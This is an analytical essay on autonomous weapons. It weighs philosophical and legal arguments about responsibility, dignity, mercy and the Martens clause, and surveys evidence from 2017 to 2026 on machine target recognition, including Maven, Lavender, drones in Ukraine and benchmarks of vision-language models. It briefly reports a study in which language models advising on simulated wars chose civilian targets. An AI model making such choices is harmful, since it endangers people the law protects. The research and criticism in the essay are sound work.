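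Defenders of the doctrine think armies can adapt it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility among many people, so we need not look for a single culprit. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on which existing doctrines of criminal law could cover these cases. MacIntosh (2017) considers the problem fairly ordinary. A robot, like a soldier or a police officer, is an agent we send out and do not directly control, and people have long dealt with such arrangements in morality and law. He makes an exception for the technical limits of robots, which affect when a commander can responsibly send one.

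Heyns suggested naming the responsible person before the weapon is deployed, fitting it with recorders, and reviewing the footage after every lethal use. These measures would ensure that someone answers for an attack, but they may not be fair to that person.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!* explains how the unfairness could arise even with a human in the loop. An operator who supervises many machines at once is likely to fall into automation bias. His superiors may accuse him of delay if he stops to think, and a court may accuse him of carelessness if he doesn't. He could be blamed for decisions he made only formally.

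The same post says that somebody has to decide in advance what a robot will accept as a white flag, which may be a muddy shirt or a handkerchief. If the robot accepts anything that looks like a flag, the enemy will soon learn how to dress to avoid attack. If the setting is stricter, the robot will sometimes shoot people who are surrendering. Whoever chooses the setting accepts some wrongful deaths in advance, so it is reasonable to question that person about them.

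### Whether a machine can judge, and why it kills

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that better technology could not remove. They also wanted arguments that did not apply equally to driverless cars. John Danaher summarized one of these arguments in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people can write it down as a complete set of rules.
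2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

A conclusion about war also requires the premise that whoever decides to kill must be able to exercise moral judgement. For the claim about codes, Purves and his colleagues relied on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that any set of moral rules, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong. Arkin's cemetery rule is a good example, because it would have protected mortar crews as well as mourners.

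Danaher challenged the assumption that a machine needs a complete set of written rules. A machine can learn from many examples without its programmers stating the principle that connects them. The Gradient likewise criticizes Purves and his colleagues for relying on an outdated picture of AI. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because engineers now train most advanced systems on examples. It does not prove that a trained system exercises moral judgement, since a system could reproduce people's verdicts on thousands of cases and still go badly wrong on an unfamiliar one. But the argument from codes was meant to rule out moral judgement in any possible machine, and it fails to do that.

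Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had another argument, which would apply even to a machine that always reached the right verdict:

1. There is something morally wrong with sending an agent to kill if it cannot act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons, because it has no attitudes about what counts as a reason.
3. There is therefore something morally wrong with sending an autonomous weapon to kill, even if it attacks only the right people.

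"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015) compares the machine to a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but is indifferent to the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him. The paper also imagines a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets but enlisted because he wanted to kill people of a certain race. It argues that his motives still count against sending him, especially if a state recruited such people as a matter of policy.

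The usual reply is that many of the things and people armies already use do not act for the right reasons either, and that a missile has no reasons at all. The missile is a poor example, because a person normally chose its target, possibly for good reasons, and Purves and his colleagues objected specifically to handing over that choice.

Conscripts are a harder case for Purves and his colleagues. A conscript may shoot because his sergeant told him to, because he is afraid of prison, or because everyone else is shooting. We don't normally think these motives make his lawful shots wrong. Purves and his colleagues distinguished a few unsuitable recruits, whom no army can keep out entirely, from a policy of recruiting them. But conscription is also a policy, and a state that conscripts a million men knows that many will fight for reasons unconnected with justice.

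A defender of conscription could answer that a conscript can at least care about the right reasons. That is a real difference, but it concerns what the soldier might do in a different situation, such as showing mercy, rather than why he fired. It also doesn't settle whose reasons matter. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that autonomous weapons inherit their goals from people. If a commander has a just reason for the attack, perhaps his reason is enough.

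Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted that their objection must be weighed against benefits such as sparing civilians. They considered a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. They agreed that it would be an improvement in sparing civilians, but by their own account it would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because it would choose its victims without acting for the right reasons. It is hard to give this objection much weight if it applies to a mine only once the mine is made safer for civilians.

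### Dignity

Heyns offered his own reason for wanting a human decision. He believed that somebody must decide to use lethal force and take on the moral cost of each life lost. When he presented the report, UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quoted him as saying that "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Killing someone without denying his dignity requires a person to deliberate about taking his life.
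2. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, nobody deliberates about taking that particular life.
3. An autonomous weapon therefore denies the dignity of the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets.

Heyns drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued that international humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to kill. Asaro considered a killing without such a decision inherently arbitrary, however accurate the machine. Heyns compared this to the courts, noting that we may let a machine judge whether a tennis ball was out but not try a defendant, and that most legal systems are reluctant to try defendants in their absence.

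Some of the legal support is weak. Heyns cited the Hague Convention's rule that combatants must be commanded by a person, but an autonomous weapon can have a human commander too. The comparison with courts is also imperfect, since a soldier under fire, unlike a defendant, cannot speak in his own defence.

The dignity argument has difficulty with artillery. A gunner who shells a wood has never seen the men in it and does not consider their lives individually. Killing them this way respects their dignity no more than killing them with a robot would. If dignity required deliberation about each death, most of the killing in both world wars would have violated it, including attacks that nobody thinks the law should have forbidden. Such deliberation is often not feasible with artillery, and Heyns partly allowed for this when he wrote that machines rule out a moment of deliberation "in those cases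 where it may be feasible".

A supporter of Heyns can say that the gunner's commander at least decided to attack the men in that wood at that time. The user of an autonomous weapon may know only that it will attack a certain kind of target somewhere in a large area over several hours. This difference is one of degree, small for a weapon that searches one field for ten minutes and large for one that searches for people across a province for a week. The argument from dignity is therefore a better reason to limit time and area than to ban every autonomous weapon.

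Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a soldier dies by a machine's decision or a human's. They look for an objection to autonomous weapons that does not apply equally to long-range weapons guided by humans. They propose that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only in favour of other humans who can understand the value of a life. A commander who passes this permission to a machine breaks the agreement. This is an ingenious way to distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery, but soldiers do not sign any such agreement with the enemy. Someone who doubts that dignity requires a human decision can equally doubt that soldiers limit their permission to humans.

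Sparrow returned to the subject in 2016 in *Robots and Respect*. He now thought the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted areas, was stronger than critics usually admitted, but he still defended the intuition that something about it was ethically wrong.

Human Rights Watch argued in its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* that autonomous weapons dehumanize people by reducing them to data points. This argument has some force for a weapon that fires at anything with the heat and outline of a person. But the law of war also allows soldiers to attack people because of a few facts about them, as when a sniper shoots a man knowing only that he wears an enemy uniform.

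Heyns also argued that if machines take over the killing, people might not learn from war as they did after the world wars. The leaders who made the main military decisions in those wars saw what they had done, he wrote, and founded the United Nations to prevent another such war. This argument is plausible but speculative. Leaders would still decide to start wars, and there are many other explanations for why the great powers have avoided another world war.

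### Mercy

Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to kill. George Orwell, who fought against Franco in the Spanish Civil War, described doing so in his essay *Looking Back on the Spanish War*. He had gone out to shoot at enemy soldiers when a man jumped from a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature. He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking about getting back to his own side.

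In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, describes hiding with his team on a hillside in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six walked around them with some goats. She was scouting for Taliban fighters, and the soldiers later realized she had been carrying a radio. Scharre believed the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it.

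These stories support an argument about protection:

1. Human soldiers sometimes spare people whom they could lawfully kill.
2. An autonomous weapon would kill everyone it had orders to kill and could lawfully kill.
3. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would therefore remove a protection that people now have.

Orwell's runner is better evidence for this than the girl with the goats. Once someone has thought of her case, a programmer can write a rule against shooting children, even where the law allows it, and a robot able to recognize a child would follow it every time. But nobody writing rules of engagement would have thought to exempt men who were holding up their trousers. A robot lacks the ability to be moved by something nobody anticipated. Heyns expressed a similar worry when he warned the United Nations that machines built never to fall below the minimum standard might also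 be unable to rise above it.

But the emotions that make soldiers merciful also make them cruel. Arkin had based his case for robots on a survey in which troops in Iraq admitted to abusing civilians. Like Arkin, Heyns expected robots to be free of those emotions. He added that robots do not rape, and would not torture unless someone programmed them to.

Nobody knows which effect is larger. Investigators can count the bodies after a massacre, but a man whom a soldier decided not to shoot seldom finds out, and no army keeps a record of him. In his 2025 article on the "fetishization" of the human, Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare robots with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his anger, and that psychology gives us no reason to expect such a person on a battlefield. He is right that two good stories do not establish how soldiers usually behave, though stories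 about atrocities do not establish it either.

### Refusal

Soldiers can also refuse to fire on their own people. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had shot at demonstrators one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters and went to prison. The army went in without him and killed many people.

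The argument from refusal is about power more than about feelings:

1. A ruler who wants to use an army against his own people needs the cooperation of many soldiers.
2. If autonomous weapons replaced the soldiers, he would need the cooperation of far fewer people.
3. Autonomous weapons would therefore remove a check on such rulers.

Heyns's report considered how states might use robots to suppress demonstrations and domestic enemies. It cited an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A government might regard that as an advantage, and people living under an elected government might also prefer forces that do not stage coups.

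The reply about cruel emotions is much weaker here. The possibility of refusal can protect people even if few soldiers would refuse, because a general who fears it will be more careful about giving the order. Someone could program robots to refuse, but the ruler would probably control the programmers, who are easier to replace than an army. However, Xu's case shows that one refusal may achieve little when enough other people obey. The argument also applies to teleoperated weapons if a few loyal operators can control a large fleet.

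### The Martens clause and public opinion

The Martens clause takes its name from the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. Governments first included it in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare, and a modern version in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I covers both civilians and combatants. Campaigners use its appeal to public conscience to argue that autonomous weapons are already unlawful, or at least that governments should prohibit them:

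1. The law forbids weapons that offend the dictates of public conscience, even if no treaty mentions them.
2. Autonomous weapons offend the dictates of public conscience.
3. The law therefore forbids autonomous weapons.

The first premise is disputed. Heyns told the United Nations that the clause prohibits weapons that run counter to public conscience, as if it were a rule in its own right. Schmitt, in his 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, treated the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law. Since treaties and custom already contain detailed rules on weapons and attacks, he saw little role for it.

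The International Court of Justice considered the Martens Clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant. Britain accepted that the lack of a specific ban did not make nuclear weapons lawful, but denied that the clause alone could make them unlawful. The court called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. If the clause did not settle the matter for nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to do so for a robot. It may be more useful as a reason to negotiate a treaty, because a treaty does not depend on whether the clause has legal force of its own.

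A survey published in 2021 offers some evidence for the second premise. Ipsos conducted it in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It told respondents that the UN was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of autonomous weapons, and that these systems, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Of the respondents, 62% were opposed and 21% were in favour. About two-thirds of the opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

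The wording is reasonably fair, but it leaves out the alternative. People answer without having to choose between a robot and a conscript, and without being told that either would kill fewer civilians. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested the effect of such information on Americans in a 2016 study. Support for the weapons rose significantly when he told people that other countries or armed groups were developing them.

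Most people oppose autonomous weapons when a pollster describes them in general terms, but some of them change their minds when circumstances change. This does not prove that their opposition is shallow, because people can sincerely hold a moral view and still make exceptions to it. But a "dictate" of conscience suggests a firmer view than one that depends on what the enemy is building.

### Sparing soldiers

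The moral case for autonomous weapons begins with the people who would otherwise have to fight. In 2010, before he helped write the paper against machines that lack the right reasons, Strawser defended what he called the principle of unnecessary risk. It leads to this argument:

1. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose him to deadly risk if a less risky means would do as well, unless that means is unjust or makes the world worse.
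2. Autonomous weapons could achieve some good military goals at less risk to soldiers.
3. In those cases, commanders ought to use autonomous weapons, unless doing so is unjust or makes the world worse.

Strawser originally applied the principle to remotely piloted drones in a just war. A post on the Blog of the APA uses it as a foundation for developing autonomous weapons, and describes spears, guns, tanks and planes as earlier steps in moving soldiers away from danger. Strawser and his two co-authors also found the extension to autonomous weapons compelling, even though they thought there was a serious moral reason against such weapons. The two views are consistent because the principle holds only if other things are equal.

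For many missions, teleoperation already provides most of this benefit. A pilot in an office a thousand miles away is about as safe as he would be if the drone chose its own targets. Strawser's principle supports full autonomy only when using a human operator would make the mission fail or put somebody in danger. In 2007 Sparrow described two such situations, one in which the enemy jams the radio link and one in which the fight is too fast for a person to react. In both, a state that keeps people in control could lose to one that doesn't. Sparrow considered this dangerous because once one army adopted full autonomy, every other army would be pushed to follow. A commander whose soldiers are about to die may see the same risk of losing as a reason to switch the system on.

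The proviso about making the world worse matters too. Heyns warned that governments may go to war more readily when they do not expect to lose soldiers. Total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people. For example, if robots cut deaths in the average war by 40% but the number of wars doubled, total deaths would increase by 20%. Nobody has good evidence for either number. Heyns also thought that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might attack civilians in the country that sent the robots.

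Tanks and high-altitude bombers also made war safer for their users, and few people think armies should give them up for that reason. Heyns answered that a war in which one side risks nothing except money is different in kind and closer to one-sided killing. That describes a powerful state using robots against poor insurgents, but not two armies that both have robots, or a country defending itself against invasion with too few soldiers.

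### If robots killed fewer civilians

Saving soldiers would be a weak argument for autonomous weapons if more civilians died as a result, but supporters hope that fewer would. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a robot need only perform better than the average human soldier, not be morally perfect. Heyns himself reported the view that armies might have a duty to use robots that could follow the law better than people.

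Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement chooses the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misses things, while a robot with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would wrongly attack 15 more people than the robot. Anyone who insists on sending the soldier has to explain to those 15 people why their lives matter less than having a human make the decision.

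Heyns held that if machine decisions to kill are wrong in principle, no number of lives saved can justify them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought there was always a moral reason against using autonomous weapons, but that significantly better behaviour by the weapons could outweigh it. Their position is easier to defend, because the people whose lives could be saved have at least as much claim to respect as the enemy soldiers whom the argument from dignity is meant to protect, and most of them would presumably want to be saved.

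Even a robot that made fewer mistakes would obey a ruler who ordered it to fire on a crowd, and would probably hit more of the people it aimed at. A lower error rate also would not show that the robot should act alone. If its advantage lies in finding and recognizing targets, an army could have it propose targets and leave the decision to a person, provided there is time and the person really considers it. The fair comparison would then be between a robot acting alone and a person using the same sensors and software. An argument for sending the robot alone also needs measured percentages, because Danaher's are invented.

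## What machines have shown at telling people apart, 2017 to 2026

Sharkey wrote in 2012 that armed robots could not tell combatants from people immune from attack, but neither he nor the lawyers who answered him had measurements. Armed forces have since used image recognition in several wars, and researchers have published many tests of it. The results are hard to compare because telling people apart involves three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

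The easiest task is to detect a person, which means finding whether and where one appears in a picture. It is harder to recognize what the person is wearing, carrying or doing, such as a uniform, a rifle or raised hands. The hardest task is to judge whether the law allows an attack on this person at this moment, which is a question of legal status. A system could detect the farmer in the valley and recognize his rifle without error, and still not establish whether he was an insurgent or a man minding his goats. Nearly all the published figures cover detection and recognition.

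### Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the project sent its first algorithm to the Middle East that December to analyze footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. The figure combines all three categories, so it does not show how accurately the algorithm identified people, and none of the categories separates civilians from combatants.

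Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the Americans their first chance to try Maven in a conventional ground war. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to sort satellite images, soldiers' social media posts and other material. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to about 30% in snow.

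A tank is much larger and more distinctive than a person, so these figures probably overstate how well a machine would find people. The reports do not include the soldiers' score in snow, which would show how much of the drop was due to the software. The comparison also dates from before 2025, and recognition software has improved a great deal since, so it does not show what current systems can do.

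The corps kept using Maven despite its lower score. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) treats Maven's adoption as a success. Maven could sort through far more data than people could unaided, and people reviewed what it found before anyone acted. A system that is wrong 40% of the time can be useful for suggesting where an analyst should look, even if it is unfit to fire weapons.

The drop in snow is an example of how image recognition often fails when conditions differ from those in its training data. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test* quotes a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, on another case. An experimental program did well when developers tested it on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. When they switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was correct about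 25% of the time but still gave its answers a confidence of about 90%.

That is a problem for Arkin's certainty threshold, because this program would have passed a threshold of 85% while getting three out of four targets wrong.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

DARPA's Squad X programme tried to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings, partly by using machines to detect people nearby. Paul Scharre described one of its experiments in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose retold it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Eight Marines spent six days helping engineers train the detector, according to Futurism. The Marines then tried to reach it without setting it off.

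A detector failed to spot any of eight people, Business Insider reported. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another moved along disguised as a tree, holding fir branches. Scharre's explanation was that the engineers had trained the detector on people walking, not on people moving in these ways.

The test was tiny, nobody has given its exact date, and the public knows it mainly through one book. Engineers could have fixed the fault by adding examples of somersaults and boxes to the training data. But the system failed at detection, the easiest task, which even Sharkey thought sensors could do. Anderson and Waxman's rule about holding fire near people protects only those the weapon detects. Civilians under shellfire crouch, crawl, lie under blankets and carry children on their backs, so they may look as little like a detector's training data as the Marines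 did, even though they aren't trying to fool it.

Armies keep trying to fool detectors. In June 2026, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* described Russian military vehicles painted in vivid zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory said the paint makes the vehicles look unlike the images used to train the classifier. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, since engineers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. A classifier's accuracy may therefore fall within months of being measured, and may recover after retraining.

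### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that circles over an area before it dives. It became famous in 2021 as the first autonomous weapon to have hunted people down, because of one paragraph in the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The letter covers a civil war in which Turkey supported the government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's forces.

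In a paragraph reprinted in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

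The "or" leaves open which of the two weapons attacked any given convoy. "Remotely engaged" could mean that an operator was flying the drone. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do, but someone might have used it in another mode that day. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such a system had killed anyone. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously at all, though STM had an obvious interest in saying so.

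Even a confirmed autonomous attack would have little bearing on Sharkey's claim, because retreating soldiers have not surrendered and generally remain lawful targets. Judging whether the Kargu-2 could apply distinction would require a record of whom it attacked, whom it passed over, and who those people were, which the panel did not provide.

### Lavender

Lavender is software that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, helped the army choose whom to bomb in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It is not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes. But it bears on legal status more directly than anything else in this section, because its reported purpose was to identify members of armed groups from records about them, and a camera cannot show membership.

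Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, published the account in April 2024. He relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts.

By these accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point there were about 37,000 of them. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, even though the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked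 people with a loose connection to militants or none.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking whether the target is male would remove women whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would not catch any mistakes about men.

Abraham wrote that the army got its accuracy figure by manually checking several hundred of the people Lavender had selected. The 10% error rate is therefore the share of selected people who did not belong on the list, and if that rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were listed in error. But the officers had checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A clerk or a civil defence worker could be affiliated with Hamas and still be a civilian whom it is illegal to attack. By the law's standard, the error rate could have been well above 10%.

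The Israeli army (IDF) rejected the story in a response to the Guardian. It said that it attacks only military targets and operatives, and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It said that the "system" in the story was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

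Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. They may differ partly because practice departs from written orders. Tired officers can spend only 20 seconds on the independent examination an army requires. But the accounts also contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant, and no outsider has audited the system. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a serious criticism of the method, but it does not provide a measured error rate. The only such figure for Lavender still comes from anonymous officers describing their army's internal check.

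### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, and a small attack drone often loses contact with its pilot just before it reaches its target. Manufacturers therefore fit it with a computer that can finish the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that software takes over for the final 500 metres on the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone that dozens of units use. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind it, told NPR that this kind of software can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human.

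The best-known figures for such guidance come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives its main numbers: autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so units needed one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial. Manufacturers want to sell drones, but salesmanship alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

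A hit rate measures how often the drone reached what the pilot had marked, not whether he should have marked it. If he mistakes a family's car for an army vehicle, better guidance makes the drone more likely to kill the family.

CSIS also reported on automatic target recognition, in which software points out possible targets. The software's range had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in good conditions. It could identify tanks, artillery, other vehicles and infantry, and its makers designed it to spot decoys that fool people. Range doesn't measure how often the software is wrong, either. Infantry are also easy to identify on a stretch of front that civilians have left, because almost anyone still there is a soldier. Software that only detected people would score well there, but it would be disastrous in a town because it would identify civilians as infantry.

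CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian side that searched for, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself. In June 2026, however, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front two years earlier in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had destroyed a truck and killed a couple of soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near Chasiv Yar and treated it as unconfirmed.

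Kokhanovskyy makes drones and was speaking at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy, so his word alone is weak evidence that the test took place. If it did, his description suggests that the drones did not have to tell civilians from soldiers. The army would have been relying on the absence of civilians, which Schmitt had said was a lawful way to use such a weapon.

The second report has more physical evidence behind it. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarizes the New York Times' investigation. Ukrainian officials and outside specialists said that operators had sent the drone to that station, and that its software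 chose a target during the final approach. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching a tank.

The investigators drew on wreckage from several drones and found no antenna for remote control. They did find a small Nvidia computer that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars, and unencrypted files listing the categories of object that the software would attack. This is much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim, although it reached the press through one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) called the drone fully autonomous, but The Insider reported that a person picked the station and the software picked the tank.

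As far as anyone has reported, the drone's software was searching for tanks and did not classify people at all, so the three deaths were not a case of mistaken identity. Even a drone that recognized civilians perfectly would have killed the same three people if it had no instruction to act on that information. The simulated drone that Diller and colleagues tested for DARPA had a similar fault, because it classified civilians well but still marked targets beside them.

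Ukrainian specialists still expect to need operators. One told the news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told the agency that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. Jamming creates pressure for more autonomy, however, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worried that it would "completely push aside human targeting".

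### Surrendering to a robot

In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced to arms industry workers that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians in it had surrendered. The account rests on his government's word. The Decoder warned that unmanned does not mean autonomous. CSIS found that people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. The machines Zelenskyy listed were low wheeled and tracked vehicles, unlike the humanoids that also went to Ukraine.

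Such surrenders are evidence about people rather than machines as long as people are watching through the cameras. They show that a soldier can surrender to a machine and that the image is sometimes clear enough for the operator to recognize it. That counts a little against Sharkey, who had listed surrender among the things a robot's sensors could not detect. At least sometimes, the image contains the necessary information, so the machine's limitation is in interpreting it.

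An operator several kilometres away can also risk waiting, because if a man with his hands up turns out to be hiding a grenade, the operator loses only a machine.

But the advantage shrinks when one operator has many machines. In an essay reported by DroneXL (2026), the US Army's General Mingus wrote that one person can now run a whole drone swarm or several ground robots at once. He also wrote that soldiers under constant surveillance feel dread even when they see no drone. More soldiers may therefore want to surrender to machines while each operator has less time to notice.

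Researchers have considered using software to recognize people and objects that are protected from attack. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, a proposal from 2021, rates the recognition of protected symbols, signs of surrender and possibly people who are hors de combat as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". In its demonstration, which was one of the easier tasks, a standard program found the Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most people with a right to protection wear no emblem, so an autonomous weapon would have to work out from ordinary or infrared video whether someone was wounded, unarmed or surrendering. Both papers propose systems, and neither includes a test on surrendering soldiers.

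### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The newest tests show how good the components have become and what researchers choose to measure. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested freely available models on a new set of military images, taken from the air and from the ground, with small and half-hidden objects. The set has two categories, "person" and "vehicle". The researchers wanted to reuse models trained on civilian scenes, so they put tanks in the same category as cars and buses. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model can tell a tank from a bus.

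In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) added heat images and night scenes to an existing collection of drone photographs of military scenes because it covered too few real conditions. Such work might have helped Maven in the snow, but it is still about finding military objects.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector for security cameras. On 2,191 images that its developers had kept out of training, 94.3% of its alarms were correct (its precision), and it found 90.2% of the weapons (its recall). It would have spotted the farmer's rifle most of the time, but in the valley where half the civilian men carry rifles, that would not have shown whether he was a fighter.

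Something close to a surrender detector exists too, built for a robot that carries objects on a hanging tray. *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026) explains how the robot finds people who have raised a hand, so that it can drive towards them. The training labels mark a person as "hand-up" if either wrist is above the average height of their nose, eyes and ears in the image. This rule works well for the tray robot, but on a battlefield it would give the same label to a soldier surrendering, a child waving and a man about to throw a grenade, and it would miss a wounded soldier lying on his side.

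Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, are a more serious challenge to Sharkey's position because they can use the whole scene. Such a model might infer from the goats, the stick and the time of day that the man with the rifle is probably a herder. This at least imitates the common sense that Sharkey thought machines lacked.

*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models without training them for the task. On one of its datasets, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between about 55% and 65%, depending on whether they could choose from a list of answers and whether they reasoned in steps. CLIP, an older model used as a baseline, scored between 5% and 11%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would very likely do better. Sharkey had allowed that machines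 might achieve some limited visual discrimination within fifty years, and they achieved it much sooner.

Other researchers have tested the decisions language models make when told what the targets are. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every model chose some civilian targets. The models were advising on military plans and did not have to identify targets from camera images, so these errors came from their decisions rather than from misidentification. *WARBENCH* (2026) also concerns military decisions, and uses only scenarios since the Second World War so that modern humanitarian law applies to them.

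None of these tests has a model watch real people and sort them into civilians, fighters and those who have surrendered, and there may be no public test that does. Armies may have run such tests in secret. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, the most obvious place for one, focuses more on ethical reasoning than on recognition.

### How often people get it wrong

A machine's errors mean little unless they are compared with those of the people it would replace. The 84% in the Maven comparison is one of the few published figures for human accuracy, and it is for identifying tanks. The evidence on how well humans identify people consists mostly of individual cases.

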